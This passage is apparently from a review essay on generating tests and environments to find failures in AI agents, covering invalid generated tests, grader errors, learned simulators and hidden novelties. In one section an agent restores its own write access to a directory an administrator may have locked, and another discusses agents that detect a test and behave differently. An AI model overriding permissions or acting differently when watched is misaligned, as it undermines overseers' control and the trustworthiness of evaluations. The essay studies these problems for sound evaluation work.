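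Choosing combinations adaptively mainly reduced the number of attempts needed to produce usable tests. For the airline agent, the program needed an average of 52 attempts to produce 50 tests, compared with about 75 when it picked combinations at random, because many random combinations were unusable. For a retail agent, it needed about 53 attempts with adaptive choice and 71 with random choice. Each method found fewer than one failure per run on average. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that adaptive choice finds more failures, though with so few failures it was unlikely to detect a difference.

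In the full test suites for four agents, the altered requests exposed 10 of the 12 faults that an expert confirmed, while a similar number of tests written from the policy statements alone exposed the other 2. The researchers also planted eight faults in each of two agents by rewriting passages of the agents' policies. The tests caught all eight in the airline agent and four in the retail agent.

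### When the test is at fault

A search for low scores will find broken tests, just as it finds mazes with a walled-in goal, and the false failures can far outnumber the real ones. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 tests, of which a fifth are faulty. The agent fails 1% of the sound tests and is wrongly marked as failing half of the faulty ones. The tester then sees 8 real failures and 100 false ones. A search that builds on these failures would then produce mostly variants of the broken tests.

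It is realistic to expect a fifth of generated tests to be invalid. In Lin and colleagues' four test suites, between 12% and 26% of the tests were invalid, for instance because they were based on a false assumption about a customer's account or checked for behaviour that nothing required. Even valid tests can produce false alarms. An expert on the team reviewed every failure on valid tests and confirmed a fault in 12 of 15 cases. For AgentEval, an earlier test generator that the team rebuilt for comparison, the expert confirmed only 6 of 18. The expert knew which generator had produced each test, so the review was not blind.

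Language models are only partly reliable at checking the tests. Lin and colleagues compared three models with the expert on the validity of 60 tests. The best model agreed with the expert on 85% of them, and the other two agreed on about two thirds. In a separate sample of test runs, all three models made the same two mistakes, blaming the agent for failures that the expert did not think were its fault.

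AGNI avoids many such errors because it settles most questions by running code. It checks that the old solution fails and the new one passes by running them, not by asking a model to judge. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, concludes that methods for checking correctness are well established, while research on how to judge diversity, complexity and realism lags behind. But correct code can still have gaps. For example, a grader may depend on something that the change has broken, and then fail an agent that completed the task by a different route from the reference solution.

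Defects can also spread through a whole set of tasks. In *LegoEnv*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) build environments from shared parts, so repairing one part, such as by adding a missing tool, updates every environment that uses it. They report that failures trace back to a few shared causes. Fifty failures in a test may therefore all come from one faulty tool.

A grader that works as intended may still reward the wrong behaviour. In the read-only example, the agent succeeds by restoring its own write access. If an administrator had locked the directory on purpose, the agent should stop and ask, but AGNI would count that as a failure. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can complete a task by breaking rules it should have followed, and they suggest building environments that test whether agents stay within their permissions. This matters even more in training, because an agent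 that practises on such tasks might learn to treat every restriction as an obstacle.

### When the agent recognises the test

An agent that infers it is being tested may behave differently than it would in real use. It might look harder for planted obstacles or focus on what a grader is likely to check. A model can also have encountered a benchmark in training, as Gemini 3 probably encountered ARC Prize's puzzles.

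Memorisation could also explain part of the adaptation gap. A model that has memorised a solution to a public benchmark task does well on the original task and badly once that solution stops working. The average gap was smallest on Terminal-Bench 2, an established benchmark, which is slight evidence against this explanation.

Comparing pairs of tasks partly controls for an agent's suspicion that it is being tested. Both versions have the same instruction and run in the same kind of container, so an agent that suspects a test from those clues will suspect it in both. Only suspicion aroused by the change itself can distort the gap between their results. The nohup script could arouse it, since an agent that opens the script will see that it is written not to start the server the agent needs. If that makes the agent more thorough than it would be in real use, the measured gap is too small.

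Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 rate how likely each change was to occur in practice. It gave 72% of the 345 changes a 4 or 5 out of 5, ten changes a 2 (technically possible but contrived), and none a 1. These ratings may be too high, because the same model had generated the changes. It also rated each change from a description and the edited files, whereas an agent encounters the change in the middle of a task. A change that often happens in real systems can still look planted when everything else in the container is neat and new.

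Scripted conversations can also reveal to an agent that it is being tested. Lin and colleagues' program writes all the user's messages in advance and sends them in order, whatever the agent replies. A customer who ignores the agent's questions, or who asks whether an arrangement would be allowed instead of asking for it, may be easy to recognise as a tester.

A first step would be to read the agents' reasoning for signs that they suspected a test, and compare those runs with the rest. Singh and colleagues already have a model label every step of a run as inspecting, retrying, revising and so on, and adding a label for suspecting a test would be a small change. This approach would miss any agent that suspected a test but didn't write that down.

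## Can a generator produce obstacles its designers never thought of?

A search reports a failure only if two conditions hold. Its generator has to build the level, and its checker, the rule or person that decides whether the agent succeeded, has to mark the agent's run there as a failure. An argument about the limits of any search follows from this:

1. The search runs the agent only on levels in its design space, Θ.
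2. It reports only the runs that its checker marks as failures.
3. People settle both the design space and the checker before the search begins.
4. An obstacle that no level in Θ contains therefore stays hidden however long the search runs, and so does a failure that the checker doesn't register.

If *C*(π, θ) is 1 when the checker marks policy π as failing on level θ, and 0 otherwise, everything a search reports belongs to the set

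{θ ∈ Θ : *C*(π, θ) = 1}.

More computing uncovers more of this set but doesn't enlarge it.

What a search finds also depends on the grader. AGNI's grader would pass an agent that unlocked a directory an administrator had locked on purpose, so a search could build thousands of such directories and never report a breach.

The argument is valid, but a search can still find obstacles its designers didn't have in mind, because people can write a generator's rules without knowing everything those rules produce. KataGo's developers knew the rule against repeating a position and trained the program under it, but the gift attack still worked. A search can therefore find rare settings and unforeseen combinations, as long as the checker registers the failure. Finding new kinds of obstacle requires expanding the design space, which researchers have tried to do in several ways.

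### Terrain without a list of obstacles

The original POET described each course by a few hand-picked numbers, such as the height of the stumps, so it could only rearrange obstacles that someone had already listed. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced the numbers with a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and returns the ground's height there. The first networks are so simple that they produce only flat or evenly sloping ground, but the ground becomes more intricate as mutations add units and connections. In theory, such a network can produce any profile at any resolution.

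Courses drawn this way have no stump heights to compare, so the researchers needed a new measure of novelty. They based it on how a course ranks the agents:

1. Run every current and archived agent on the new course.
2. Cut off scores below a lower limit or above an upper one, since agents that fail outright or succeed easily reveal little.
3. Replace the scores with ranks, scaled to run from −0.5 to 0.5.
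4. Take the average distance between this list of ranks and those of the five most similar courses.

Suppose five walkers have the ranks (0.5, 0.25, 0, −0.25, −0.5) on flat ground. The last one walks with a leg raised, which wastes energy on a flat course. On a course with high stumps, the raised leg helps it step over them, so it comes first and the others keep their order. The ranks are now (0.25, 0, −0.25, −0.5, 0.5), and the distance between the two courses is √(4 × 0.25² + 1²) ≈ 1.12. A course that looks quite different from the flat one but leaves the order unchanged has a distance of zero from it, though the original POET would have counted it as new.

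On the old type of course, the new measure needed 82% more computation than the hand-designed one to reach the same diversity. But the new measure also works where nobody knows which features matter.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the supply of new courses was running out by counting the courses that were neither too hard nor too easy for all agents so far and that some agent later solved. In the original POET, the count levelled off after about 20,000 rounds. In Enhanced POET, it was still rising after 60,000, though slightly more slowly from round 30,000. The researchers attribute the slowdown to harder courses, which take longer to learn. The comparison changed both the algorithm and the terrain, but the new novelty measure had only matched the old one on the old terrain, so the richer terrain is probably the main cause of the difference.

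They also repeated the original POET's comparisons with direct training and a gradual curriculum, using 15 courses from the early, middle and late parts of five runs. Both methods could solve early courses but did significantly worse than POET on the middle and late ones. As in the original comparisons, POET had already solved the courses used.

The network returns a single height for each position, so it can't produce a tunnel or an overhang, and nothing on the course can move or break. Wang and colleagues expect that even this network will eventually run out of new terrain that the walker could physically cross.

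The difficulty filter imposes another limit. If a new kind of obstacle defeats every agent in the population, the program discards the course as too hard. A stress test would have to keep such courses and show in some other way that they can be solved.

### Changing the goal along with the map

Unlike the methods described so far, *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025) searches over the agent's task as well as the level. The levels are grids of up to six rooms with keys, balls, coloured squares and doors. A task is a short program called a reward machine, which moves from one state to the next when a certain event occurs. For "go to a ball, then go to a red square", the program stays in its first state until the agent faces a ball, then stays in its second until the agent reaches a red square, when it gives a reward of 1.

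Most random pairs of task and level are impossible, such as a task to open a red door in a level with no doors. ATLAS applies robust PLR and ACCEL to these pairs. Its edits can move an object, add a room, or add a step to the task. If the agent completes only part of a task, ATLAS can turn the completed part into an easier problem, or start a new problem from the point the agent reached.

Agents trained on random pairs solved almost none of the test problems. Agents trained with PLR or ACCEL did far better. Their average results were about equal, but ACCEL's agents did better on their worst problems. One version of ACCEL started with a single room, a single object and one-step tasks, so all complexity came from edits. Agents trained with this version also did well on the 150 problems that the researchers designed by hand.

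Varying the task expands both what the generator can build and what the checker can recognise, because the same reward machine defines each new task and provides an exact test of whether the agent completed it.

The vocabulary of the tasks is still fixed. Every event is facing an object, carrying it, or seeing it next to another one. The rules allow 49 descriptions of an object, such as "a ball" or "a locked blue door", so there are 49⁵, or about 282 million, five-step tasks that use only facing events. Nobody could have looked through them all, and some may combine with a map in ways that nobody expected. But no task can involve a guard or a request for permission, because Furelos-Blanco and colleagues defined no events for either.

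### Environments written as code

A generator that writes in a general programming language isn't limited to a fixed vocabulary. In *OMNI-EPIC*, Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024) had language models write Python environments for a simulated wheeled robot. In one call, a model reads several related tasks from an archive, including tasks the robot failed to learn, and proposes a new one in plain words. In another, a model writes the code for the world, the reward and a separate check of success. If the code doesn't run, the model gets the error message and up to five attempts to repair it. In a further call, a model compares the task with similar ones and rejects it if it isn't interestingly new. The robot trains on each accepted task, starting from the policy it learned on the most similar solved task.

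The researchers started the archive with three tasks, none of which had moving objects. Over a run of 200 rounds, the models added moving platforms, buttons, levers and moving obstacles, though this run skipped the training and assumed that the robot learned every task. If the generator had worked from a list of parameters, someone would have had to add each of these to the list first.

Obstacles based on other people's ideas can still surprise the designers of a particular test, so it matters less to a tester whether the obstacles are entirely new. The models learned from vast amounts of human writing, and moving platforms are common in video games. Faldor and colleagues searched online and found no copies of the generated environments, but they can't rule out that some resemble environments in the training data.

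In principle, Python can express any environment that a computer can simulate, so the search is limited by how likely the model is to write a given program. If the model would write a particular obstacle once in a trillion attempts, the search will almost certainly never find it, even though it is within the design space. The filter for interest narrows the range further. It relies on a model's estimate of what people find interesting, so it may reject obstacles that people overlook. For example, it might have rejected something like KataGo's weakness against rings, which human players apparently missed for years.

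Faldor and colleagues say the main remaining limit is the simulator, because the code has to run in one existing physics program. They suggest letting the models modify simulators or write new ones.

Errors in the generated success checks are a more immediate problem for testing. In one study, 50 participants agreed with the checks 72.7% of the time. If the participants were right, more than a quarter of the checks' verdicts were wrong. A search for agent failures would collect many of these errors, as it does with faulty tests of customer-service agents.

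A later system limits rule changes more tightly. Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026), in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, trained agents for Craftax, a survival game in which players gather materials, make tools and fight down through a dungeon. A language model writes levels as Python code, which runs on an unchanged game engine. The code can alter the landscape, the player's starting equipment, combat damage, the conditions for unlocking a new floor, and the goal.

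The program, DiCode, starts from an existing level that the agent solves at least half the time, favouring levels with high learnability. It skips levels that already have a successor the agent solves at least a quarter of the time, which spreads the search over different lines of descent. The language model then receives the level's description and the agent's results on that level and in the ordinary game, and writes a successor. In one case, the agent had become good at making iron armour with materials and workstations nearby, so the model removed this help and extended the goal.

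The table shows average returns in 1,024 unseen worlds. Mitsides and colleagues trained eight agents with each of the first two methods and five with each of the others.

| Training method | Mean return |
|---|---|
| DiCode | 48.6 |
| Ordinary training on the game (best rival method) | 41.6 |
| DiCode, choosing the starting level at random | 46.4 |
| DiCode with a language model about a third the size | 45.9 |
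| DiCode with a language model about an eighth the size | 44.4 |
| DiCode, changing only the goal | 42.8 |
| DiCode without the agent's results or an existing level | 41.1 |

Two of the rival methods, PLR and SFL, choose levels adaptively, but neither beat ordinary training. They could choose only among random seeds, which determine the layout of the terrain but not the rules or the starting equipment, so the useful variations were unavailable to them. A larger space that included those variations did not help by itself either, since the version of the generator that received neither the agent's results nor a level to build on did no better than ordinary training.

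DiCode's agents also beat gnome warriors in 15% of episodes and gnome archers in 11%, while agents trained with the other methods never beat either. When DiCode chose the starting levels at random, these figures fell to 0.6% and 0.1%, although the average return hardly changed. These results are for training, so they don't show how many failures such a search would find in a frozen agent.

The fixed engine ensures that the game's mechanics work properly, but it also limits what the model can invent. Mitsides and colleagues acknowledge that the model can rearrange and adjust the mechanics but can't create entirely new ones. DiCode tests new code only with a short trial run, which catches crashes but not mismatches between a level and its description.

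### Simulators learned from video

A learned world simulator is a neural network that predicts what an agent would see after each action. It learns its objects and rules from video, so nobody has to write them as code. In robotics and driving, testers can use it to create scenes that would take months to program or be too dangerous to stage.

Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis, built such a simulator on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, a model that generates interactive 3D worlds. The simulator produces matching data for the car's cameras and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. Waymo says it can simulate events such as a tornado or an encounter with an elephant. According to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*, the company says that most simulators learn only from a firm's own driving data, whereas Genie 3 learned from a broad range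 of videos. This allows Waymo to simulate situations that none of its cars has encountered, such as snow on a road lined with palm trees.

A traffic simulator that contains only cars, cyclists and pedestrians could not produce the elephant, so the design space has grown. But all of Waymo's examples are scenes that a person can easily name, and they don't show that a search discovered a weakness by itself. It is also hard to check how an elephant would react to a braking car if the fleet has no recordings of one. Google DeepMind (2025) listed further limits of Genie 3: agents in it have a restricted range of actions, it has trouble simulating interactions between several independent agents, and a simulation lasts only a few minutes. The trouble with several agents is serious for driving tests because most driving hazards involve other road users.

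Robotics offers better evidence about failures, because researchers have repeated simulated tests on real machines. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) adapted Google's video generator Veo 2 to a robot with two arms. The robot's policy chooses its next movements, the simulator generates what the robot's four cameras would show, and the policy responds to those images. The researchers compared the simulated results with more than 1,600 trials on real robots.

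The researchers first tested eight versions of the policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction similar to the training data. The simulator ranked the versions accurately, but its success rates were lower than the real ones. They then used an image editor to add new backgrounds, toys or objects to the scenes, and built the edited scenes on real tables. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that extra toys would hurt performance the least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up the most. The videos also showed one reason the robot failed with unfamiliar objects. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a banana it knew from training.

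In the safety tests, Choromanski and colleagues generated scenes with a hazard and an ambiguous request, and a language model removed those in which the request or the picture alone was enough to tell what was safe. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it closed a laptop as requested even though scissors were lying on the keyboard. Both failures recurred on a real robot when the researchers rebuilt the scenes with props, but they don't report what share of all simulated failures did. The program didn't use the robot's failures to choose further scenes, so the tests had a larger design space but no adaptive search.

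People scored the videos in this study, which is slow, but a person can notice a harm nobody had listed in advance, such as a broken screen, while a fixed script can't. Other systems use a model that interprets images and text to do the scoring. *RoboWorld* (Jeon and Ye, 2026) used one and found a correlation of 0.989 between simulated and real results across tasks and environments. The simulator in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) also preserved the ranking of policies, although it reproduced arm movements better than contact with objects.

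A high correlation between simulated and true success rates is only weak evidence that a particular simulated failure is real. If every policy's simulated success rate were exactly 20 percentage points below its true rate, the correlation would be 1. But a policy that really fails in 20 of 100 scenes would fail in 40 of them in simulation, so at least half of its simulated failures would be false.

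As with broken tests, an adaptive search makes this worse. Choromanski and colleagues saw objects appear from nowhere while the gripper was touching something else. A search might converge on such scenes, which would then be mistaken for the robot's worst weaknesses. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) adds a related concern that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new states or exploits the simulator's errors. It is therefore most important to repeat results from cluttered, unusual scenes on hardware, although these are also the most expensive to repeat.

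### Novelties that other people devise in secret

Another approach has people other than the agent's builders invent the obstacles. In SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty), a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, some teams built generators of novelties and others built agents that had to detect, characterise and adapt to them, according to *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023). According to *NovPhy* (2023), the programme defined a novelty as a situation that violates an assumption in the agent's model of the world, whether or not anyone had stated that assumption. AGNI's later tests of terminal agents use a similar idea, but a program finds the assumptions.

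One of the test environments was the board game Monopoly. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) gives one team's results from tests run by an independent evaluator that DARPA funded separately. Each trial had 100 games against three simple programs. The evaluator introduced a novelty during one of the games and kept it in place for the rest of the trial. The novelties came in three types, labelled CN, AN and RN, and three levels of difficulty.

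| Novelty | Detection score | Agent's win rate | Best competitor's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.5% | 63.6% |
| CN, easy | 40.0% | 71.1% | 58.4% |
| CN, medium | 46.7% | 64.9% | 61.9% |
| CN, hard | 48.0% | 28.9% | 43.2% |
| AN, easy | 90.3% | 70.5% | 62.3% |
| AN, medium | 90.0% | 94.4% | 68.5% |
| AN, hard | 75.0% | 61.5% | 46.2% |
| RN, easy | 52.0% | 75.0% | 58.4% |
| RN, medium | 32.0% | 78.1% | 50.9% |
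| RN, hard | 32.0% | 81.6% | 67.7% |

In most conditions, the agent won nearly as often as usual, and in three it won more often, so a change that surprises the developers need not be an obstacle for the agent. The hard CN novelties did create an obstacle, cutting the win rate by more than half. The agent's detection score on them was twice the best competitor's, but it won fewer games, so noticing a change was not enough to cope with it. With the hard RN novelties, the agent won more than 80% of its games despite a low detection score.

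People who write novelties by hand can change anything the game's code allows, including rules that no existing generator varies. Keeping the novelties secret stops developers from preparing for a particular change. But the novelties partly followed a scheme. SAIL-ON's working group sorted them into eight levels: objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events. Chadwick, Chao and colleagues (2023) set out to map possible military surprises onto a general scheme of this type in *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain*. Such a scheme helps people remember to consider rules as well as objects, but an evaluator who relies on it too closely may neglect whatever doesn't fit.

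Testers can also use hidden novelties to estimate how often an agent would cope with new ones, which an adaptive search can't do. If a team devises 30 novelties without looking at the agent's results and the agent copes with them all, the same arithmetic as for random tests gives about 95% confidence that it would cope with at least nine in ten further novelties from that team, including ones of a new kind. Equal confidence in 99 in 100 would require about 300 novelties in a row without a failure. The estimate doesn't cover novelties devised by other people or those that arise in use.

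Designing novelties by hand takes a lot of work, because each one requires a new idea, the code to implement it, and a check that a good agent can still succeed. A novelty also loses much of its value once developers have seen it. With the effort needed for one such idea, a program can try thousands of variations and keep returning to those that cause the agent trouble. An evaluator who devises novelties without seeing the agent's results may test close to a weakness without finding it.

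The two methods can be combined. After a person adds a guard to the maze generator, a search can vary the guard's route, speed and field of view until the agent fails. The developers should not be told about the guard beforehand, and a second person should decide what counts as a failure, since the original checker records whether the agent reached the goal, not whether the guard caught it on the way.
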